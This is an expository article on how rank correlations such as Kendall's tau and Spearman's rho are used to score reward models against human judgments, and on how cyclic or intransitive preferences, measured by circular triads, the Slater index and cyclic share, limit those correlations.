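# Cyclic human preferences and the limits of rank correlation in evaluating reward models

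## How rank correlation is used to score reward models

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It equals 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and is near 0 when they have little relation. AI researchers use rank correlations to check automatic graders against people. A program and a group of human readers each sort the same answers from best to worst, and the researchers compute how well the two orders match. This method assumes that the readers' preferences form an order, but sometimes they don't. People may prefer answer A to answer B, B to C, and C to A, and no sorted list can reproduce all three preferences in such a cycle.

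Many of these graders are reward models, programs that take a prompt and a response and return a single score meant to predict which responses people prefer. Developers use the scores to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to pick the best of several drafts of an answer. Reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, in which a person called an annotator looks at two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training method, which raises the score of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The method uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the odds that one response is preferred to the other.

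A reward model is trained on comparisons but outputs numerical scores. Any set of distinct scores gives a total order, a ranking from best to worst in which every pair is decided and no cycle occurs. If a reward model scores A above B and B above C, it also scores A above C. Annotators' comparisons can violate this rule, and so can those of an AI judge (a language model instructed to say which of two responses is better), though researchers usually convert a judge's verdicts into one score per system before they rank anything.

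### Tau and rho on four responses

Suppose annotators rank four responses to one prompt in the order A, B, C, D, and a reward model scores the same four.

| Response | Human rank | Reward | Model's rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1.3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 0 |

Kendall's tau starts from pairs. Four items make six pairs. A pair is concordant if both orders place the same item higher, and discordant if they place different items higher. The original version of the statistic, which Maurice Kendall published in 1938 and which now goes by the name tau-a, is

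tau-a = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Here the model and the annotators disagree only on the order of B and C, so tau-a is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is the share of pairs on which two orderings agree minus the share on which they disagree. When there are no ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs the model gets right) minus one, so the two measures carry the same information.

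Spearman's rho starts from positions. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks, and without ties it reduces to

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items. The squared differences in the table add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80.

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho weigh mistakes differently. If a model ranks A, B and C in the right order but places D, the worst response, first, three pairs are right and three are wrong, so tau is 0. Rho is −0.2 because it squares each response's displacement, so D's three-place error counts for more than the one-place errors of A, B and C combined. Rho is usually the larger of the two in published results, and a rho of 0.8 in one paper can describe the same ordering as a tau of 0.67 in another.

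Ties complicate matters. Say the annotators find C and D equally good. The model's order now has four concordant pairs, one discordant pair and one pair that the annotators left tied. Tau-a drops to 3/6, or 0.50. A second version, tau-b, which Kendall described in 1945, corrects the denominator. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, write it as

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)).

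In this formula, C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human data, and T_m is the number tied only in the model's scores. In the example, tau-b is 3/√(6 × 5), or 0.55. Rho is 0.63, with items C and D sharing rank 3.5. The correction lets tau-b reach 1 when there are ties, but only if the model ties the same pairs as the annotators. A model that orders the other five pairs perfectly but gives items C and D different scores gets a tau-b of 0.91.

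Reward models rarely produce ties, because they return long decimals that almost never coincide. The best figures on ties come from machine translation, where researchers have graded automatic metrics against human ratings for well over a decade, most often with some variant of tau. Their experience also applies to reward models. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and automatic metrics do the same job, scoring generated text to match human raters, and that the two research communities mostly ignore each other. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, expert human scores tied on 42% to 53% of pairs, depending on the language pair, while two leading metrics with decimal outputs tied on at most 1.3%.

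A metric gets no credit in tau-b for predicting those ties. Deutsch and colleagues construct a case with six translations, four of them equally good by the human scores. One metric reproduces all the ties and gets only one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another ranks the four equal translations in order and gets six wrong. The first metric has a tau-b of 0.78 and the second has 0.77.

### What the human side has to supply

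Tau-a can be computed from the annotators' verdicts on pairs of items and the model's scores, even when the verdicts contain cycles and so don't fit into an overall ranking. For each pair, let h be +1 if the annotators prefer the first item, −1 if they prefer the second, and 0 for a tie, and let m be the same quantity computed from the model's scores. Tau-a is the average of h × m over all pairs.

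Rho cannot be computed that way. Its formula uses each item's rank, and C's rank depends on where A, B and D rank, so rho requires a complete human ranking.

Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, used both tau and rho on one set of human judgments. Three native speakers ranked corrected versions of faulty English sentences, up to five at a time with ties allowed, and the rankings were split into 5,347 pairs. To grade metrics on single sentences, the researchers computed tau on these pairwise judgments. To grade metrics on whole correction systems, they ranked the systems by running the same judgments through TrueSkill, a rating algorithm that turns match results into one score per player. They then computed rho between that human ranking and the metrics' system scores. A metric called SOME got a tau of 0.56 on the sentences and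 a rho of 0.87 on the systems. The gap reflects the change of task as well as the change of coefficient, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The distinction is less clear in practice because common software for tau, such as the function in Python's SciPy library, takes two lists of numbers as input. An analyst with raw votes is therefore tempted to convert them into scores first, which puts the human preferences in an order for tau as well.

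### Ordering responses, systems and reward models

The most direct use of rank correlation is to compare how a reward model and people order several responses to one prompt. In *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on four fifths of the human preferences in the same grammar data and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. Their better model, built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, picked the correction that people preferred 84% of the time and had a tau of 0.62. Without ties, 84% accuracy would mean a tau of 0.68; different handling of ties, or averaging over groups of sentences, could explain the lower figure. OpenAI's far larger GPT-5, used as a judge, scored 83% and 0.63, and an older metric that compares edits with a reference correction scored 50% and 0.17. *IF-RewardBench* (2026)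 likewise uses tau-b to compare judges' scores with human preferences among several responses.

Cycles threaten this use directly, since the model has to match human preferences among a handful of responses. How visible the cycles are depends on how researchers collected the data. An annotator who ranks five sentences cannot produce a cycle, because a ranking has no way to record one, but the same person could produce one by comparing the sentences two at a time. Three annotators whose individual rankings contain no cycles can still produce one when researchers pool their votes.

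Researchers also use rank correlation to check whether an automatic grader ranks whole AI systems in the same order as a human leaderboard. The leaderboard is usually Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request, read two anonymous responses and vote for one. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) took 4,000 of these comparisons among nine systems and had five AI judges decide each one again. They then fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to the human votes and one to each judge's decisions. Tau-b between the judges' rankings and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, and rho ranged from 0.22 to 0.97. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so the two best judges each reversed 2 pairs, the median judge 6, and the worst 15. These results contradicted Han and Kim's preregistered hypothesis that the median tau-b would exceed 0.8.

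The human votes in that study covered 33 of the 36 pairs of systems. The fitted ranking still orders all 36, inferring the missing three from each system's record against the others. This inference is reasonable if preferences are transitive, but it can give the wrong order if they are cyclic.

Reward models can also rank systems. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 graders, including eight dedicated reward models, on 63 systems. One reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked systems by the average reward of their responses. Its ranking had a tau of 0.82 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.83 for the best grader. Graders that were better at judging single responses were not always better at ranking systems, because the distribution of errors matters as well as their number. A grader that makes few mistakes, but makes most of them in favour of one system, will rank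 that system too high.

Work at this level often doesn't use the individual votes. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-judge rankings of 22 models with the Arena leaderboard, using the published scores because the underlying battles were unavailable. With one judge, the average tau was 0.48 across 22 choices of the "anchor", the model against which the judge compares all the others. Part of the shortfall from perfect agreement could in principle come from human votes that fit no single ranking. The published scores can't settle this, because Arena fits them with a Bradley-Terry model, which produces a ranking whatever the votes are. Any distortion from cycles therefore enters when the leaderboard is made, and readers can't detect it from the final tau.

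Researchers also use correlation to check whether the reward models that do well on a benchmark are the useful ones, by comparing benchmark scores with results from later use. A prominent example is RewardBench 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and collaborators, which has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, a reward model must give its highest score to the one right response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the right ones.

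Malik and colleagues tested what these scores predict by running 113 reward models through best-of-N sampling. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. A reward model's average on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked. This is Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it is not comparable with a tau of 0.87. The benchmark was less predictive when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. It separated the poor ones from the rest, but decent and good ones led to about equally good chatbots. Some high scorers did badly, chiefly those that had a different starting point from the chatbot in training, such as reward models that started from Llama Instruct when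 the chatbot started from Tulu 3, another descendant of the same Llama base model. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) run the same kind of check on reward models that should follow one user's tastes, and report that their benchmark predicts both best-of-N and training results better than earlier personalised ones.

Cyclic preferences matter much less when rank correlation compares reward models' benchmark scores with their later test scores. Each score is a single number, so both sets of scores already put the models in order. Cycles can affect the result only through the human data behind the scores. That effect is limited in RewardBench 2, because most of its labels record whether an answer is correct or follows an instruction. Malik and colleagues chose such labels partly because they regard human preferences as a subjective target. Cycles can have more effect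 on a benchmark whose labels are human votes.

The problem therefore arises with both responses and systems, and three items are enough to show it. Suppose that, for responses A, B and C from the earlier example, most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Each pair has a clear winner, so we can still count concordant and discordant pairs. But the reward model's scores rank the three responses in a single order, which can match at most two of these preferences. The highest possible tau is therefore (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3.

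## What counts as a cycle, and how cyclic a set of comparisons is

The cycle that limits tau to 1/3 is a cycle among majorities. It depends only on which response won each pair, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a 95–5 win. Before asking how often such cycles occur in human data, we need to distinguish them from things that resemble them and decide how to measure them. The usual measures can give very different values for the same votes.

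### Majority tournaments and circular triads

A majority tournament is a graph with one point for each item and one arrow for each pair of items. The arrow runs from the item that won most of the votes to the item that lost. A majority cycle is a loop of arrows. If the tournament has no loop, it is a total order.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities two at a time and said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. By majority, London beat the other five, Paris beat everyone except London, St. Gallen beat the remaining three, Barcelona beat Milan and Stockholm, and Milan beat Stockholm. The numbers of wins are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A tournament among six items has that list of wins exactly when it is a total order, so these students' majority preferences contain no cycle.

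The smallest cycle has three items, which form three pairs. Either item in a pair can win, so there are eight possible outcomes. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) point out in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* that six of the eight give an order. In the other two, each item wins once: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the same loop in reverse. Such a loop is called a circular triad, whether it occurs in a majority tournament or in one person's choices.

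When voters have compared every pair, any cycle of more than three items contains a circular triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way, so a tournament with no circular triads has no cycles.

Majority preferences can be cyclic even when no individual's preferences are, a result known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

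### Stochastic transitivity

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so statisticians usually define transitivity using probabilities. The most common version, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A beats C at least half the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out two stricter versions. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least the lower of the other two win rates, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the higher. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, then A must beat C at least 50% of the time under the weak condition, 70% under the moderate one and 80% under the strong one.

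Some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every majority if and only if the weak condition holds for every three items.

Weak stochastic transitivity is still a condition on proportions of choices. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) separate variability, where a person's preferences change over time, from structural inconsistency, where the preferences held at one moment violate transitivity. Someone who switches from day to day among the three rankings in the Condorcet example violates weak stochastic transitivity without ever holding a cyclic preference. Regenwetter and colleagues use this possibility to challenge much of the experimental evidence on individual choice.

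### Ties, missing comparisons and random error

Weak stochastic transitivity can fail because of a tie. Suppose voters split evenly on A and B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. If A and B are equally good, they should do equally well against C, but B wins and A loses. Okahara and colleagues count this as intransitive, but it is milder than a circular triad because the order B, C, A contradicts neither of the two clear majorities. A researcher who counts both kinds will find more inconsistency than one who counts only circular triads. In *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), the maximum number of inconsistent triads among four items is two when judges must choose, and four, which is all of them, when judges may declare a tie.

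An even split is also ambiguous, because the tournament looks the same whether voters see no difference between the options or form two equal camps with strong, opposite views. As an example of indifference, 67 students in the Vienna survey had no preference between Milan and Barcelona, and 50 had none between St. Gallen and Stockholm.

A missing comparison differs from a tie because nobody has said that the two items are equal. Some gaps are harmless. For example, 91 of the students overlooked the question about Paris and Milan, but 212 answered it. If nobody has compared a pair, however, checking only triads can miss a cycle, because a long cycle may have no comparisons between its non-adjacent items. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows a case with six items in which every triad that voters compared in full is consistent, but the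 preferences form a cycle through all six.

Random error can produce cycles where the underlying preferences have none. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 69% of the time, and we collect one vote on each pair, the three votes form a circular triad 22% of the time. With 25 votes on each pair, the three majorities form one about 4% of the time. More votes help here because each pair has a true winner. If voters are indifferent among the three items, every majority is a coin toss, and the chance of a circular triad stays at 25% for any odd number of votes per pair.

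Maas and colleagues deal with error in one person's choices by asking about each pair several times. They assume the person has a fixed true preference for each pair, and that each answer matches it with probability above one half. If that probability is 0.7, five identical answers are about 69 times as likely to reflect the true preference as to be five errors in a row. At 0.6 the ratio is under 8. They therefore treat a cycle made of unanimous answers as a possible genuine intransitivity and leave it unordered, but resolve cycles that depend on 3–2 splits into an order.

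Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, who introduced the circular triad in 1940, also did not see it as mere error. Iida (2009) reports in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* that they gave three possible reasons for a judge's circular triads. The first, and the only one that collecting more votes addresses, is that the items may differ by less than the judge can detect. The other two are that the property being judged may not lie on a single scale and that several influences may be at work at once.

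### The Bradley-Terry model and the cycle-sum condition

So far, only the winner of each pair has mattered. The Bradley-Terry model, on which reward models rely, also makes a claim about the size of each win. It gives every item a score s and sets

log(p_AB / (1 − p_AB)) = s_A − s_B,

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. The left-hand side is the log odds of A over B. It is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%, and it changes sign when A and B trade places.

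Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores can reproduce a set of log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. A cycle here is any closed path through pairs that people have compared, regardless of which item won each comparison. The condition is necessary because the model's log odds on the path from A to B to C and back to A add up to (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A), which cancels to zero. It is sufficient because we can set A's score to zero and work out every other score by moving along the comparisons. If all the cycle sums are zero, every route to an item gives the same score. The scores are then unique, apart from a constant added to all of them.

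Jiang and colleagues compare this to currency exchange. If a trader changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and always ends up with the starting amount, each currency has a single value that explains all the rates. They also show that when voters have compared every pair, checking the cycles of three is enough.

If response A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the vote, the majorities form the order A, B, C. They also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, since A's 60% against C is no lower than the other two figures. But the log odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41, and under the Bradley-Terry model they would sum to zero. Odds of 60–40 are 1.5 to 1, so from the first two results the model predicts that A beats C by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the vote rather than 60%.

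The votes therefore have a cyclic component, a part of the log odds that no set of scores can reproduce, but no majority cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, make the same distinction between cyclicality, which concerns the sizes of the preferences, and intransitivity, which concerns their directions. They combine an evenly spaced order with a loop of varying strength. The resulting preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity when the loop is weak, and only weak stochastic transitivity when it is stronger. The majorities become cyclic only when the loop is more than twice as strong as the gap between neighbouring items. In the 60% example the loop is half as strong as that gap, which is the most that strong stochastic transitivity allows.

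The cycle sum also measures how much more likely a loop is in one direction than in the other when each pair gets one independent vote. In the 60% example, the chance of the loop A over B, B over C, C over A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%. The chance of the reverse loop is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 9.6%. The first is 1.5 times as likely, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, the cycle sum. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, some loops will still occur by chance, but both directions are equally likely.

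Fitted scores can contradict a majority even when there is no majority cycle. In the Vienna survey, St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 votes to 134. Cattelan fits a Thurstone model, which is like Bradley-Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, and it scores Barcelona slightly higher (0.333 to 0.325) because Barcelona did better against Milan and Stockholm. That difference is far too small to be meaningful, but Xing constructs a three-item example with no sampling error in which every majority agrees with the order A, B, C and the Bradley-Terry fit still ranks B first.

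### Counting circular triads

The oldest measure of inconsistency is the number of circular triads, d. Kendall and Babington Smith found that there is no need to inspect every triad, because each item's record of wins and losses is enough. In the form that Jiang and colleagues use,

d = n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) × (sum over all items of (wins − losses)²),

where n is the number of items. In a total order the records are as unequal as possible, and the second term cancels the first. For the six universities, wins minus losses are 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5. The squares add up to 70, so d is 8.75 − 8.75, or 0.

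At the other extreme, five responses, A to E, are arranged in a circle, and each beats the next two (D, for example, beats E and A). Every response wins twice and loses twice, so the second term is zero and d is 5 × 24/24, or 5. Half of the ten triads are therefore circular.

No tournament of five items has more. With an odd number of items, each can win exactly half its contests, which gives a maximum of (n³ − n)/24 circular triads. With an even number, each item has an odd number of opponents, so its wins and losses differ by at least one and the maximum falls to (n³ − 4n)/24. Kendall and Babington Smith used these maxima to define a coefficient of consistence, written with the Greek letter zeta:

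- for odd n, zeta = 1 − 24d/(n³ − n);
- for even n, zeta = 1 − 24d/(n³ − 4n).

The coefficient is 1 for the universities and 0 for the circle of five. It needs no correct answer to compare with, so *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses it to test whether language models that compare items in pairs are consistent within a single run.

Random guessing gives a coefficient above 0 on average. If a judge tosses a coin for every pair, one triad in four is circular on average, and the expected coefficient is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n. That is 0.5 for five items, 0.3 for nine and 0.03 for 99. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance with five items, but much more consistent than chance with 99.

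Kendall and Babington Smith also proposed a significance test of whether a judge's choices differ from coin-tossing. Iida tabulates the largest numbers of circular triads that still count as evidence of an order at roughly the 5% level: 1 for six items, 3 for seven, 7 for eight and 13 for nine. With five items or fewer, even a perfect order is not significant. Of the 1,024 possible tournaments of five items, 120 are total orders, so a judge who guesses will produce a perfect order 12% of the time. The test rules out only guessing, so a judge can pass it with fairly inconsistent choices. Nine items with 13 circular triads, for example, have a coefficient of only 0.57.

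*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) gives confidence intervals for estimating the coefficient from a sample of votes when some contests are close and others lopsided. The intervals rely on a large number of items, so they suit a leaderboard better than a set of four responses to a prompt.

### The Slater index

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting cyclic triples only by simplicity and convenience, and he proposed counting pairs instead. The Slater index is the smallest number of pairs that must be reversed to turn a tournament into a total order. This equals the number of majority preferences that the best possible ranking gets wrong.

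For the circle of five, the order A, B, C, D, E contradicts three results: D over A, E over A and E over B. No order does better, and there is a short proof. The ten results split into three separate loops:

- A beats B, B beats D, D beats A;
- B beats C, C beats E, E beats B;
- A beats C, C beats D, D beats E, E beats A.

A total order must contradict at least one result in each loop, and no two loops share a pair, so it contradicts at least three results. The Slater index is 3.

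Often, more than one order achieves the minimum. By symmetry, an order that starts at B, C, D or E and goes round the circle does as well as the one that starts at A. A single circular triad has three best orders, one for each result we might reverse.

The Slater index treats narrow and large majorities alike. A weighted version counts each reversal by the margin of the vote. Suppose ten people vote on each pair, and A beats B 9–1, B beats C 8–2 and C beats A 6–4. Reversing any one of these results removes the cycle, so the Slater index is 1, but the margins are 8, 6 and 2 votes. The weighted version therefore reverses C's win over A, which has the smallest margin, and leaves the order A, B, C. That order contradicts 9 of the 30 votes. Seven of these are minority votes that would remain even if we could keep all three majorities, and the cycle accounts for the other two.

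Mathematicians call this calculation the minimum feedback arc set problem. Isaak and Narayan define a feedback arc set as a set of arrows whose reversal leaves a graph without loops. Finding the smallest such set amounts to finding the best-fitting ranking, so the same problem arises when researchers build a human ranking from votes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. But nine systems have only 362,880 possible orders, and a computer can try them all.

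### The share of cyclic energy

Jiang and colleagues proposed a measure that uses the log odds themselves. It is based on the Hodge decomposition, which splits a set of pairwise preferences into a part given by differences between the items' scores and a cyclic part. When voters have compared every pair equally often, an item's score is the sum of its log odds against all the others, divided by the number of items, n. Subtracting the score differences from the original log odds leaves the cyclic part.

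In the 60% example, A's score is (0.405 + 0.405)/3, or 0.270. B's is 0 and C's is −0.270.

| Pair | Log odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
| B over C | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
| C over A | −0.405 | −0.541 | 0.135 |
| Sum of squares | 0.493 | 0.438 | 0.055 |

The cyclic component has the same value on all three pairs, taken in the order A to B, B to C, and C to A. The two components are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total sum of squares. The cyclic component's share of that total, which Jiang and colleagues call the cyclicity ratio, is 0.055/0.493, or one ninth.

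Unlike the Slater index, the share is easy to compute even for thousands of items, because the scores come from an ordinary least-squares fit. If some comparisons are missing, the cyclic component splits further into two parts, one for loops of three and one for longer loops around the gaps. The six-item circle, which a count of triads does not detect, appears in the second part.

The cyclic share needs careful interpretation because it is rarely zero, even for very orderly data. For n items in a perfect order, with the same margin on every pair, it is (n − 2)/(3n). This gives one ninth for three items, whatever the margin, so the 60% in the example doesn't affect the result. The share is 26% for nine items and approaches one third as n grows. It is above zero because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the top item should beat the bottom one by much more than it beats its neighbour, and any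 shortfall counts as cyclic.

Sampling error also adds cyclic energy, usually a lot. Singh and Davidov note that preferences among n items can vary in n(n − 1)/2 independent directions, and only n − 1 of these correspond to scores. The rest are cyclic, so if the log odds are pure noise of equal size on every pair, the expected cyclic share is (n − 2)/n, or 78% for nine items. A measured share means little without an estimate of how much noise alone would produce. Xing makes this estimate for Arena votes and finds that the cyclic share exceeds it.

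The cyclic share can be very small when there is a clear order and plenty of votes, as in the Vienna survey. If we split each "no preference" answer evenly between the two universities, the share is about 1%. With around 300 votes per pair, we would expect sampling error alone to produce at least that much.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to Netflix customers' ratings of six films. The cyclic share was 0.30 when they used the difference between the fractions of customers who preferred each film, and 0.77 when they used average differences in stars. They report 1.15 for a third version, based on ratios of ratings, but a share of a total should not exceed 1, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The method did trace the inconsistency to the pair *Witness* and *October Sky*, for which the cyclic effect in two triads was 3.6 and 4.1 times the gap between the two films' scores. These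 two films also changed places depending on how the researchers computed the ranking.

### Where the measures disagree

Regenwetter and colleagues give an example of how a count of cycles may be a poor measure of the distance from an order. Suppose someone comparing items numbered from 0 to 101 always prefers the higher number, with one exception. If the exception is that they prefer item 0 to item 2, there is one circular triad, completed by item 1. If the exception is instead that they prefer item 0 to item 101, there are 100 circular triads, because every item from 1 to 100 completes one. Both sets of preferences are one reversal away from a total order, so both have a Slater index of 1.

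In general, reversing two items k places apart in an order creates k − 1 circular triads. Whether this is a flaw in the measure depends on its purpose. A voter who prefers the worst item to the best has arguably done something odder than one who confuses two items ranked close together, and the count of triads reflects this. But if the reversal was accidental, a single mistake has created 100 cycles.

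The coefficient of consistence is almost the same in the two versions. With 102 items, the maximum is 44,200 circular triads, so the coefficient is 0.99998 in the first version and 0.998 in the second. The difference is clear with fewer items, as the table shows. In all the invented cases, the winner of each pair has 60% of the vote.

| Comparisons | Circular triads | Consistence | Slater index | Cyclic share |
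|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three items in order | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Three items in a cycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five items, each beating the next two | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Nine items in order, but the third beats the first | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Nine items in order, but the last beats the first | 7 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Six universities (Vienna survey) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

When all margins are equal, the cyclic share is (n − 2)/(3n) + 16d/(n²(n − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the number of cyclic triads. For a given n, the share and the triad count therefore determine each other. The share provides additional information only when some majorities are larger than others.

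The Slater index can also be higher when the cycles cast less doubt on the ranking. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. If each group of foods forms a circular triad, the Slater index is 2. Six foods in a perfect order, except that the fourth beats the first, also have two circular triads, but their Slater index is only 1. The gourmets' votes still support a firm ranking of the two groups and leave doubt only about closely matched foods within each group, whereas the single reversal in the other case casts doubt on the positions of four foods.

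A set of votes with a majority cycle can have a lower cyclic share than a set without one. For three items with equal numbers of votes on each pair, a share below one third rules out a majority cycle and a share above two thirds guarantees one. Between those values, there may or may not be a majority cycle. Suppose A beats B with 51% of the vote, B beats C with 51% and C beats A with 90%. This is a majority cycle, and its cyclic share is 36%. If instead A beats B with 70%, B beats C with 70% and A beats C with 51%, there is no majority cycle, but the cyclic share is 63%. In the first case, no reward model can have a tau above 1/3 against the majorities. In the second, a model that ranks the responses A, B, C has a tau of 1.

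## Whether one person's preferences can be cyclic

The Condorcet paradox shows that pooled votes can form a cycle even when no voter's preferences are cyclic. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether one person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The answer matters for reward models because a model can still try to match an annotator's order when the annotator makes mistakes in reporting it, but cyclic preferences have no order to match.

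### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cyclic preferences by offering Harvard students choices between five gambles, a to e. From a to e, the payoff fell in equal steps from $5.00 to $4.00, while the probability of winning it rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24. The cards showed payoffs as numbers but probabilities only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better chance. A student who did both would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a, which is a cycle.

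He wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur, not how common they were, so he selected people who were likely to show them. In a preliminary session, 18 students chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. Eight mostly chose the higher payoff when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance of winning when they were a and e, and only these eight continued. Over five weekly sessions, each faced all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers hard to remember.

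Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test, and nearly all the violations were where he had predicted them. Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. In this student's majorities, each gamble beats the next two around a circle, the same pattern as in the invented case of five responses, and 98% of the energy in the log odds is cyclic. One of the ten majorities is very thin, though, because the student chose d over a only 11 times out of 20.

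The students didn't notice that their choices were intransitive. One of them described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it, but doubted that it would lead to intransitive choices. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

The result depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability.

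### Preferences that change between choices

Regenwetter and colleagues object that choices like these need not come from a cyclic preference. They imagine a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. After 30 offers of each pair, she has picked the alumni center (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, B over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and C over A 20 times. Her choices look cyclic, but she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays.

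A person whose order of preference changes from day to day can make majority choices that form a cycle, even if each day's order is transitive. This is the Condorcet paradox with days in place of voters. A violation of weak stochastic transitivity therefore rules out a single fixed order that the person misreports less than half the time, but it doesn't prove that the person ever had a cyclic preference. Cycles can also come from forced choices, because people who like two gambles equally must still pick one, and random picks often form cycles.

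Regenwetter and colleagues propose a mixture model instead. The person always has a complete ranking of the options, but the ranking can change from moment to moment. The probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. In this model, the person never chooses against their current ranking, and any ranking can occur, with any probability.

The model still rules some choices out. If the adviser picks C over A at some moment, her order at that moment must place C above B, or B above A, or both. The probability of C over A therefore cannot exceed the probability of C over B plus that of B over A. Rearranging gives a form of the triangle inequality,

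p_AB + p_BC + p_CA ≤ 2,

where p_AB is the probability of choosing A over B. The adviser's three probabilities of two thirds add up to exactly 2, so she is as cyclic as the model allows. A second adviser in the story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30%. These add up to 2.1, so no mixture of orders can produce them, even though the majorities form the order A, B, C.

With five gambles there are 20 such inequalities, two for each set of three, and together they are equivalent to the mixture model. Participant 1 in Tversky's experiment violated six of them. The largest sum was 2.15, for a over c, c over e and e over a. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that sampling error could easily explain violations of this size with 20 choices per pair (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only participant 3 did so significantly, and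 participant 6 was borderline. One significant result at the 5% level is weak evidence when Tversky chose these eight people because they seemed prone to cycles.

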